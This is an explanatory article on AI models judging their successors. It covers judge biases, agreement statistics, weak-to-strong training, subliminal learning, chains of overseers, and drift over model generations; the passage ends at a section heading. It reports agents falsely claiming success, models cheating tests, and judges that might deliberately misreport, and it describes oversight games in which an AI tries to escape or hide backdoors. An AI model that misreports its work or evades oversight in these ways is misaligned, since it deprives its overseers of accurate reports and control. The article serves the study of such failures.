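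Long-run safety is hard to judge by results because finding a rare harm by counting takes many trials, and each failure must be one that people can tolerate. If a model causes no harm in n independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident only that the risk per trial is below about 3/n. After 1,000 safe trials, the risk could still be close to 0.3%, or about 3,000 harmful outcomes in a million uses. This limit applies to real use only if the trials resemble it. A model could pass every test and still cause harm in a situation that nobody thought to test.

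These gaps matter more for judging successor models than for judging most other things. By Amar Ujala's count, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each launched about one major model a month in 2026. At that rate, if the results of a model's advice take a year to appear, the company will have released about a dozen newer models. Results also come too late for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, because the result would be the harm people are trying to prevent.

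Developers also train models on whatever they can measure, so a successor is likely to improve most at tasks with countable results. METR's November tests fit this pattern, since models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. A model could beat its predecessor on every task that can be scored and still give worse advice. Finding that out before release requires someone to read the advice, and that job may go to an AI.

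## How AI judges work and where they go wrong

Marking long answers takes people a lot of time. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models on 413 questions about business decisions in Europe. For each question, two experts each spent about five hours marking the answers, which came to more than 4,000 hours in total. The researchers also had a language model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, mark all the answers. Few developers can pay for that much expert time whenever they want to compare two checkpoints, so many rely on an AI judge.

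### From rubric to result

A developer who sets up an AI judge usually starts with a rubric, which lists the qualities to mark. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used a rubric for medical answers that covered accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness, each on a scale from 0 to 5. In EuroExec, the expert who wrote a question also wrote a checklist of 5 to 10 things that a good answer should contain.

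The developer puts the rubric, the question and the answers into a prompt. The prompt in the medical study included instructions for the judge to act as an expert US physician and not to guess which model had written which answer.

The prompt also determines whether the judge scores each answer, chooses the better of two, or ranks a whole list, and these formats can give different impressions of the same judge. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.2 places higher. Terra probably scored all the answers low, so its preference for its own showed only in the ranking. A developer can also see how close a decision was from the probability the judge assigned to each possible verdict.

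The order in which a judge sees two answers can decide which one wins, so careful developers ask twice and swap the order the second time. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured this effect using four families of downloadable models from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts, and four judges compared all six pairings of the families in both orders, making 9,312 judgements. The judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time, and swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of cases.

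The Gemma judge reversed 78.8% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, which is more than random wavering can produce. If a judge chooses a given answer with probability q each time, its two verdicts differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which never exceeds 50%. The Gemma judge was therefore mostly following position. Averaging the two verdicts cancels this effect, but it turns every reversed pair into a tie, so the developer loses any information the judge could have provided about that pair.

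The last step is to combine the verdicts into a win rate or an average score. If there are several judges, the developer can take a majority vote, average their scores, or give more weight to judges that agree more closely with people.

### Agreement beyond chance

Before trusting an AI judge, a developer can compare its verdicts with human ones on a sample. The share of matching verdicts is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. If an AI judge and a person each preferred the new model on 80% of prompts and chose independently, they would match on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of prompts. A match rate of 80% would therefore be only 12 percentage points better than chance.

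Cohen's kappa, one of the measures that James (2026) reviews in *Counting on Consensus*, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If both verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 80% match rate would give a kappa of 0.6. Researchers often label ranges of kappa with words such as "moderate" or "substantial", but James points out that they don't all accept the same thresholds.

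People often agree only moderately. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two researchers compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and chose A, B or a tie. They agreed on 66.5% of pairs, a kappa of 0.482. On the 266 pairs where they agreed, the panel of AI judges gave the same verdict as the researchers 57.1% of the time. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched the researchers on 42.1% of those pairs, so the panel was only somewhat useful.

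Kappa suits verdicts that fall into categories. For rankings, researchers often use Kendall's tau, which is based on how often two rankings put a pair of items in the same order. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Two sets of scores can correlate perfectly without agreeing, for example when a judge always gives one point more than an expert.

### Experts and an AI marking the same answers

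EuroExec directly compares human and AI marking for models released in 2026. Its 47 experts came from finance, marketing, business and product management, and they didn't know which model had written which answer. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on a rubric, marked it against a checklist and ranked the six models' answers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was not one of the six, did the same.

| Model | Rubric score, experts | Rubric score, AI judge | Checklist met, experts | Checklist met, AI judge |
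|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them differ. The best and worst models were 1.10 points apart on the experts' rubric scores and 1.82 apart on the AI judge's. On the checklist, the AI judge was stricter with every model, and it put Fable 5 ahead of GPT-5.5 by 9.9 percentage points, compared with the experts' 3.5. A developer who relied on the AI judge would have ranked the models as the experts did, but overestimated the differences between them.

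The AI judge also agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other. Tau was 0.47 to 0.51 between the AI's rankings and a single expert's, depending on the type of marking, and 0.34 to 0.43 between two experts'. Arnal and colleagues call it wrong-headed to conclude that an AI judge represents the average expert better than one expert does, and attribute the result to the AI's more widely spread scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because tau depends only on the order of the scores, which stretching the scale doesn't change.

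A more likely reason is that each expert's ranking contains some personal variation, so a more consistent judge matches each expert better than another expert would. But consistency alone has limited value. A judge that always ranked the six models in their overall order, without reading anything, would probably also agree with individual experts fairly often.

### The case for using them

The most obvious advantage of AI judges is that they cost less. This matters most when the difference between models is small, because a close comparison can need thousands of votes, and few developers could get that many from experts for every change they want to test. EuroExec suggests, though, that people can manage with less than 4,000 hours. When its researchers redrew smaller samples, 100 questions were typically enough to separate every model from the next one down, and those would take about 1,000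 hours. But a new model may be much closer to its predecessor than these models were to each other, so comparing them could take more questions.

A developer who keeps a copy of an AI judge can also use it on every later model. Arnal and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark becomes harder to extend over time, because they lose access to the experts who marked the first six models. New experts would give somewhat different marks, so the researchers would have to work out how much of any change in marks came from the models.

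Human judgement is also less reliable than it may seem. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. In Wen and colleagues' study, people working under a time limit missed about half or more of the trained models' wrong outputs, while the best AI checker in *Hard2Verify* correctly judged most proof steps. These tasks are too different to compare directly, but a good AI judge may well be more accurate than a hurried or underqualified person.

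The case for using an AI judge is strong when its errors are equally common for both models. The main objection is that some of its errors depend on which model wrote the answer.

### Judges that favour their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality justifies. Counting how often a judge chooses its own outputs can't measure this, because the best model in a group should choose its own most of the time.

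Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. They had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with the models' names removed and the answers in random order. For each answer, the researchers calculated the average rank given by the other seven models and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it.

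All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places (95% range 1.18 to 1.26). GPT-5.6 Sol had the strongest preference for its own answers, at 2.94 places. Its share of wins over competitors implies that it ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above 99.4% of its competitors, but most of that was deserved, since the other judges also ranked it first overall. It ranked its own answers 0.97 places higher than they did. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers near the bottom, but still 0.32 places higher than the other judges did.

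The eight judges can't all have ranked their own answers correctly, though any one of them might have noticed merits in its answers that the others missed. The correct positions, from first to eighth, add up to 36, while the average positions that the judges gave their own answers add up to about 27.5.

Hiding who wrote each answer does little to prevent this, since it happened even though the main experiment hid the names. When the researchers showed the names for 200 of the questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Removing the rubric made no clear difference either (1.26 places on 100 questions). The judges were probably responding to something in the answers, such as style or the choice of evidence. In conversations with simulated patients, the effect was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. The researchers haven't finished comparing the rankings with doctors'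 opinions, so nobody yet knows which judge agrees with doctors most.

This matters for the many tests that use one judge. The medical researchers cite a review that found that OpenAI's models were the most common judges in medical AI research, and the two OpenAI models in their study had the strongest self-preference.

### Judges that favour their own family

A developer can avoid self-preference by using a different model as the judge, but the new judge may come from the same model family and have similar tendencies. Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges prefer answers from their own family, using a larger and a smaller model from each of four families. No model judged its own answers.

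Their results show that differences in answer quality can hide or exaggerate a judge's bias towards its own model family. Each comparison gave one unit of support to the winner, or half a unit to each side for a tie. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the support available to them, against an average of 46% for the other families, so it looks heavily biased. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% and the others 50.1%, so it looks fair. But Qwen's answers were the strongest in the group and Yi's the weakest. Judges from the other families gave Qwen's answers 54.4% and Yi's 42.1%, so having a judge from its own family raised each family's support by 7.6 percentage points.

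The gain was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, and averaged 6.7 across the four. It stayed about the same when the researchers took account of which answers people had preferred. A 6.7-point gain would turn an even contest into a 56.7% win rate. That is a lead of about 47 rating points, more than the gap between the first and fifteenth models on Arena's text ranking. Newer judges may be less biased, but even a much smaller bias could decide a close comparison.

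Judges seem to prefer answers from their own model family partly because those answers are more familiar. The researchers measured how predictable each answer was to the judge, using the probability the judge would have given each successive token. Tokens in answers from the judge's own family were, on average, about twice as probable as those from other families. Accounting for predictability reduced the measured preference by 61%, though the researchers warn that this doesn't prove familiarity causes it.

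### How much of it is really preference

A judge can also choose its own wrong answer without being biased toward it. If a model can't solve a problem, it may also be unable to tell its wrong answer from a better one. It might then choose more or less at random and pick its own answer about half the time.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than a competing answer, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for it anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two measurements as self-preference.

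On one mathematics test, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters voted for its own wrong answers with a probability of 54.1%, only 20 percentage points higher than for other models' wrong answers. A small Llama model voted for its own wrong answers with a probability of 30.6%, and was slightly more likely to vote for other models' wrong answers. Across 16 models and nine sets of questions, 89.6% of what earlier studies had counted as self-preference also appeared in the control. After accounting for this, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

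The researchers attribute the judges' apparent self-preference to uncertainty. Better answers can't explain it, because the researchers measured only cases where the judges' own answers were worse. They don't deny that some self-preference remains, and the larger Qwen models, for example, still showed it on several tests.

This weakens older claims more than it weakens the two studies from later in 2026, which compared different judges on the same answer. Uncertainty might explain some of the medical result. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will tend to place them all near the middle, which would raise the scores of the Qwen models' weak answers. But uncertainty can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own answers close to the top, because the other judges had placed them near the middle.

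### A predecessor judging its successor

A developer might use a new model's predecessor as the judge. If the predecessor compares the new model's answers with its own, self-preference works against the new model and may hide a real improvement. If it compares them with a competitor's answers, family preference works in the new model's favour. If the developer used the new model as the judge instead, self-preference would make it look better than its predecessor whether or not it had improved.

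The most direct evidence on how a model rates its successors comes from a study of image captions, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026). Each of 12 models that can process images wrote one-sentence captions for the same 4,500 pictures. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human-written captions for comparison and once without. The researchers adjusted the scores for how strict each judge was and how good each captioning model was. The adjusted scores show, in standard deviations, how far a judge's opinion of a particular model lay above or below the other judges' opinions.

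One of the models, LLaVA-1.5, had two successors in the group, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision. When there were no human captions for comparison, it favoured their captions about as strongly as its own. It rated its own captions 1.26 standard deviations higher than the judges did on average, LLaVA-NeXT's 1.40 higher and LLaVA-OneVision's 1.30 higher. The researchers attribute this to the successors inheriting much of LLaVA-1.5's training. LLaVA-NeXT reuses one of LLaVA-1.5's components and some of its training data, and LLaVA-OneVision learned partly from captions written by a version of LLaVA-NeXT.

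This evidence comes from one family of small, outdated models on a very narrow task, so it doesn't establish that the leading models of 2026 favour their successors when judging long answers. But the inheritance that may have caused the bias is common. OpenAI, for example, trains new models partly on responses from existing ones. A predecessor may then score its successor higher for resembling it, and this could add up over many generations. Such a judge would be least useful when a successor had improved by doing something its predecessor wouldn't have done.

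### AI reviewers and the authors' verdict

Research papers are harder to judge than captions, because a reviewer has to decide whether the question matters and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues tested AI on both writing and reviewing papers. They took the research questions from two teams' unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, and could not look up the answer because it wasn't yet public. The research teams then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a conference.

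The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The agents had done all the engineering without help, but one reviewer called the experimental choices "bizarre", and the other objected that the paper drew a sweeping conclusion from a few failed attempts.

The agents could also ask AI systems to review their drafts. A copy of the agent that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance, over many rounds of revision. Two outside reviewing tools were also critical. A third, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave this too much weight and cited it in their final reports. The AI reviews found many of the same faults as the human reviewers, but they listed the most damaging ones among many minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should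 have changed their approach. One paper received a strong reject from its human reviewer, while the agent's last review of its own work was a "weak reject".

All but one of the AI reviewers were strict, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so they can't tell whether the strict reviewers were discerning or would have rejected anything. Including good papers would have helped to answer this. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The test also covered only two papers, though a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways.

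Agents' reports of their own success are easier to check when the task has a measurable result. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether four AI agents could reproduce the findings of 100 machine learning papers. The agents claimed success on 128 of the 359 runs for which they gave a readable verdict, but an audit confirmed only 73 reproductions. At least 55 of the claims (43%) were therefore false, and the true number must be higher because the agents did not claim some of the successes that the audit confirmed. A developer who compared two models by the models' own reports would partly be comparing how readily each one claims success.

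Models can also do better on benchmarks than in the judgement of the people who would use their work. On 17 November 2026, Epoch AI published a test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that lead its benchmark-based Capabilities Index, met the standard it expects of employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

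### Why more judges may not help

One judge's preference for its own answers matters less if judges from other model families also vote. In an example from Koyama and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a picture as showing beehives and a beekeeper. There was no beekeeper, and the supposed beehives were only wood. Most of the judges gave the caption a lower score than usual, but Gemini gave it full marks. The researchers then combined the scores of five models, with weights fitted to human ratings. The combined judge scored 0.15 on a measure of self-preference, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone. Its agreement with people rose slightly on one set of captions and fell slightly on another.

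The choice of judges still matters. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of the results changed when the model families on the panel no longer had an equal say. A balanced panel offsets preferences that point in different directions, but it can't remove a mistake that all the judges make.

Suppose three judges each get 20% of verdicts wrong, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when at least two judges err. The probability that exactly two err is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%, and the probability that all three err is 0.2³ = 0.8%. The majority is therefore wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as one judge.

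Now suppose that half of each judge's errors come from a blind spot that all the judges share, so they are all wrong on the same 10% of items. For each judge to be wrong on 20% of items overall, it must also err independently on one in nine of the remaining items. A majority of three judges is then wrong on 3.4% of those remaining items, or about 3.1% of all items, which brings the majority's total error rate to about 13.1%.

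| Number of judges | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10.0% |

No number of judges can bring the error rate below 10%. Adding judges from other companies helps only if they make different mistakes. They may all favor long answers, for example. In the medical study, an answer twice as long as another ranked 1.3 places higher on average, though some of the longer answers may have been better.

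Agreement among the judges can't reveal the problem either. When their errors are independent, the three judges are unanimous on 52% of items, and 1.5% of those verdicts are wrong. When they share a blind spot, they are unanimous on 73% of items, and 13.8% of those verdicts are wrong. A developer who sent only the disputed items to a person would miss these errors. Someone also has to check a sample of the unanimous verdicts against the ground truth, or at least have them marked by a judge that is likely to make different mistakes.

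## When each generation of models judges the next

A developer who relies on a biased AI judge for one release may make one bad choice. If the model that passes then judges its own successor, the same bias can affect every later release. Models could move steadily away from what people want while each check reports an improvement. The argument for this danger has five premises:

1. As models improve, people lose the ability to check their work.
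2. Developers therefore let each model judge its successor.
3. The judging model's errors enter the successor.
4. The successor judges the next model with those errors, and may add its own.
5. Nobody outside the chain can see the drift.

The conclusion needs all five, and none of them holds everywhere.

### What people can no longer check

People can still count a chess engine's wins, check a long proof with Lean, and rank the models of 2026 by reading their answers, as the EuroExec experts did. They mainly lose the ability to check when no result arrives in time and they can only judge by reading.

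Judging whether a successor is safe is often like this. Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers intend. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) divide its tasks into crisp ones, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy ones, on which experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, researchers have to decide what a model's behaviour in safe tests reveals about its behaviour where it could do serious harm, and nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle the question.

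### Whether the predecessor has to judge

Even if people can't assess a new model without AI help, developers can choose how much of the work to give the previous model. Bowkis and colleagues describe an arrangement in which many copies of one model work with human researchers to estimate the probability that the next model is secretly pursuing its own aims. If the estimate is good enough, the developer releases the new model, which then helps to assess the one after it. At first, the models run experiments while people choose the questions and weigh the evidence. Later, people act more like a funding body reading reports from its grant holders.

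There may be no clear moment at which people stop being in charge. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, makes this point in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, where she says a paper about AI systems that create their own successors describes "a gradual handover of responsibility". In the same article, Peter Bentley of University College London calls the idea of AI producing better and better AI by itself "nonsense", partly because such systems would have to test themselves exhaustively in the real world. If he is right, those tests would also give people an outside check on the chain of models.

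### How much of the judge's error the successor learns

A model can pass on its errors by approving a successor that shares them, as a preference for models from its own family would lead it to do. It can also pass them on in training, when a developer uses its judgements as the reward or its answers as examples. A strong model trained on a weaker model's mistakes might copy them.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with models that are now long out of date. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

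gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the strong model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only imitated its supervisor would recover none of it.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On standard language tasks, a large student typically recovered about half of the gap. Rewarding the student during training for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor, raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap. The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they were still copying some errors. Larger students copied fewer.

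The results were worst on the task closest to judging models. When the students had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, they usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues also tried a chain, in which each model trained a slightly larger one. This helped with chess puzzles, but only a little with language tasks and not at all with predicting preferences.

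Later work has mostly confirmed that the method is fragile. EleutherAI, a research group, repeated the set-up and tried several refinements, but only the confidence term showed possible signs of consistent improvement. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the limits to the supervisor's quality and to training the student too long on the supervisor's labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) argues that mixing the student's earlier training with the supervisor's labels generally can't recover the truth when both are biased.

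In a later Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of predicting preferences. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small models. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise.

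The agents also found shortcuts. On a mathematics test, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could do well without learning anything from the supervisor. They also tried many random starting points and kept the ones that scored best, as companies could do by testing many variants on Arena and publishing the best. The researchers caught these shortcuts because they had the correct answers and could inspect the agents' work.

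Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain why a supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine how much harm its errors will do. A student takes on only the errors it can represent. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. A developer can't tell which case applies by comparing the supervisors with each other. If every supervisor is wrong by the same amount, their labels look exactly as they would if the truth were different and the supervisors were right.

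A small number of trusted labels can supply the missing information. The number needed depends on how many of the differences between supervisors the available data leave unresolved, not on the size of the student. Li and Cai prove this for simple learners whose output changes in proportion to their labels, so it is only a guide to how large language models behave. Still, it gives a developer a reason to keep some questions that people have answered carefully.

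### Traits in harmless-looking data

Someone who checks the training data a model generates for its successor may find no errors, even if the data change the successor. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers instruct a model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a related model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model names cats more often than it did before training.

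Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with two small downloadable models and found that the effect depends heavily on how the models are trained. The original researchers had trained these models with LoRA, which leaves a model's parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving model, one student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same instructions as in training, but in 12.9% when it had none. The rate before training was 8.9%.

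These results make it less likely that ordinary training passes on hidden traits reliably. They don't rule it out, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its training service works. The experiment also shows that reading the data is a poor way to check for hidden traits, since the numbers contained nothing objectionable.

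### The arithmetic of ten handovers

A small chance of error at each handover adds up over many generations of models. Suppose a model has a useful property, such as admitting when it doesn't know an answer, and training removes it from one successor in ten. The predecessor, acting as judge, detects 80% of these losses, and the developer repairs them. The other 20% go undetected, so each handover has a 2% chance of losing the property. If a lost property never returns, the chance that it survives ten handovers is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82.

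If a second check also catches 80% of losses, and its errors are independent of the judge's, it catches 80% of the losses the judge missed, so only 0.4% of handovers lose the property. The chance that the property survives ten handovers rises to 0.996¹⁰, or about 0.96.

The gain is smaller if the check and the judge share errors. Suppose half of each one's misses come from a shared blind spot. Both then miss the same 10% of losses, and each independently misses one in nine of the others. In total, both miss 10% + 90% × 1/81, or about 11.1%, of all losses. The check still catches 80% of losses overall, but only 44% of those the judge missed.

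| Second check | Chance of losing the property per handover | Survives 10 handovers | Survives 50 handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or one with exactly the judge's blind spots | 2% | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Half of its misses shared with the judge | 1.1% | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Independent of the judge | 0.4% | 0.96 | 0.82 |

A developer who tested the check on a random set of known losses would find an 80% detection rate in every row. To learn which row applies, the developer has to test it on losses the judge has missed.

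The 2% is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real figure. But if a company launches about one major model a month, as the largest companies did in 2026, and each model judges the next, ten handovers would happen within a year.

### Random error, bias and misreporting

The calculation treats every loss alike, but wrong verdicts have different causes that need different checks. A wrong verdict can come from random error, shared bias or deliberate misreporting, in which a judge gives a verdict that differs from its own assessment to serve some aim.

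Random errors partly cancel over generations, as they do over many votes, but biases add up. Suppose each handover changes the judge's preferred answer length by 10 words. If the direction is random, the typical total shift after 25 handovers is 10 × √25, or 50 words. If every shift is upwards, the total is 250 words. After 100 handovers, the random shifts would typically total 100 words and the biased ones 1,000.

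| Cause of wrong verdicts | Asking the same judge again | Adding judges from other families | Checking random verdicts against the ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Shared bias | No help | Helps only if the new judges lack the bias | Helps |
| Deliberate misreporting | Little help | Helps if the new judges report honestly | Helps if the judge can't tell which verdicts people will check |

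Random checks don't require another judge that is both honest and free of the bias, and they take little work when the ground truth is available. If 1% of a judge's verdicts are wrong, a person who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. A judge that deliberately misreports could report honestly whenever it expects a check, so the sample has to be unpredictable.

Models already give false reports in some conditions. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures for programming tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of its attempts. A developer therefore can't treat a model's account of its own work as evidence that the work is sound, though these results don't show that the models were pursuing a hidden plan.

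### Chains of overseers

If the gap between judge and judged is the problem, developers could keep each gap small by having a trusted model oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how well this would work in four games between an overseer and an opponent trying to escape oversight.

In Mafia, five players try to identify a secret killer among them by talking and voting. In Debate, a judge chooses between two answers after hearing a model argue for each. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a hidden flaw that the opponent has put in a program. In Wargames, the overseer tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story. The researchers rated many models as both overseer and opponent by having them play these games, and measured how those ratings rose with each model's Chatbot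 Arena rating.

They used the fitted lines to estimate the overseer's chance of success when the final opponent is 400 Arena points stronger than the first overseer. Even with the best number of steps in the chain, the chance was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate result is barely better than chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. Success rates were lower still for wider gaps.

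The games also gave some reason for hope. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, extra general ability improved the overseers more than their opponents. In Backdoor Code it helped the opponents more, mainly because stronger models were better at writing a flaw that worked, but no better at hiding it.

Whether a chain helps depends on which side has the advantage when both are equally capable. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' chances of success. Suppose each extra point of general ability adds a point of skill on either side, and the final opponent is 1,000 points more capable than the first overseer. If overseers have a 600-point advantage over equally capable opponents, a single step leaves the overseer 400 points behind, with a 9% chance of winning. With five steps of 200 points, each overseer is 400 points ahead and wins 91% of the time. The chance that all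 five succeed is 0.91⁵, or about 62%.

If neither side has an advantage at equal ability, a chain is less likely to succeed than a single step. One step succeeds about 0.3% of the time, while all five steps of a chain succeed about 0.08% of the time. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best in this case. A developer would therefore need to know that the task favours the overseer before relying on a chain, and measuring that requires tasks with known answers.

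The estimates are rough for other reasons too. The researchers told the opponents to deceive, and a model that had learned deception in training might behave differently. They treated each step as independent, so their figures don't account for blind spots that pass from one overseer to the next, which is the danger in the five-premise argument. Arena ratings are a doubtful measure of general ability, especially among the strongest models, which voters can barely tell apart.

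### Trusting a successor that one can't predict

A more cautious predecessor might approve a successor only after proving that it would behave well. Researchers studied this idea before large language models existed. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), start from Yudkowsky's point about Kasparov. If an agent could predict exactly what a smarter successor would do, it would already be as smart as the successor. The agent therefore has to trust the successor on general grounds, without knowing its particular actions. Fallenstein and Soares named the problem after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

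Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had shown in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) why a proof is hard to get. Imagine an agent that takes an action only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. Since it can't foresee the successor's actions, it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe from T really is safe. In other words, for any such statement P, it has to prove:

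if T proves P, then P is true

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb prevents this. If T can prove the sentence "if T proves P, then P is true" for some P, then T can already prove P itself. The agent can therefore vouch only for conclusions it could have reached on its own, which defeats the purpose of building a smarter successor. It could give the successor a weaker set of axioms that it can vouch for using T, but the next successor would need a weaker set still, and each generation would be able to prove less.

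Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways round part of the obstacle, but left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities. Today's models don't choose their actions by formal proof, so the theorem doesn't imply that a chain of them will fail. It is still useful because it shows that, even when the agents make no mistakes and have no bad intentions, a predecessor can't certify a successor that reasons exactly as it does without relying on something beyond its own axioms.

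### Who would notice the drift

The easiest premise for a developer to make false is that nobody outside the chain can see the drift, because the developer can ask someone outside it to check for drift. The premise was false for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, when the public noticed the model's flattery within days.

Outside correction helps a great deal, even if outsiders usually miss the loss at any given handover. In the earlier chain, with a 2% chance of losing the property at each handover and no second check, the chance that the property is still present falls to 36% after 50 handovers and continues towards zero. If outsiders have a 20% chance at each later handover of noticing the loss and having the property restored, it is present about 91% of the time in the long run (0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02)).

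Correction can be slow, though. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* compares the problem with research on Alzheimer's disease, where a 2006 paper containing clear evidence of fraud helped guide the field for nearly 20 years. Biologists could go wrong only as fast as they could run experiments, but the article warns that models training models could drift a long way in months.

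A stronger objection, from Bowkis and colleagues, is that waiting for correction may not be safe. Physicists believed in a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea, and the mistake harmed nobody. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful model is safe, they may discover the mistake only through a disaster. The 91% figure is therefore reassuring only for faults that people can survive long enough to repair.

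### The dispute over delegating safety research

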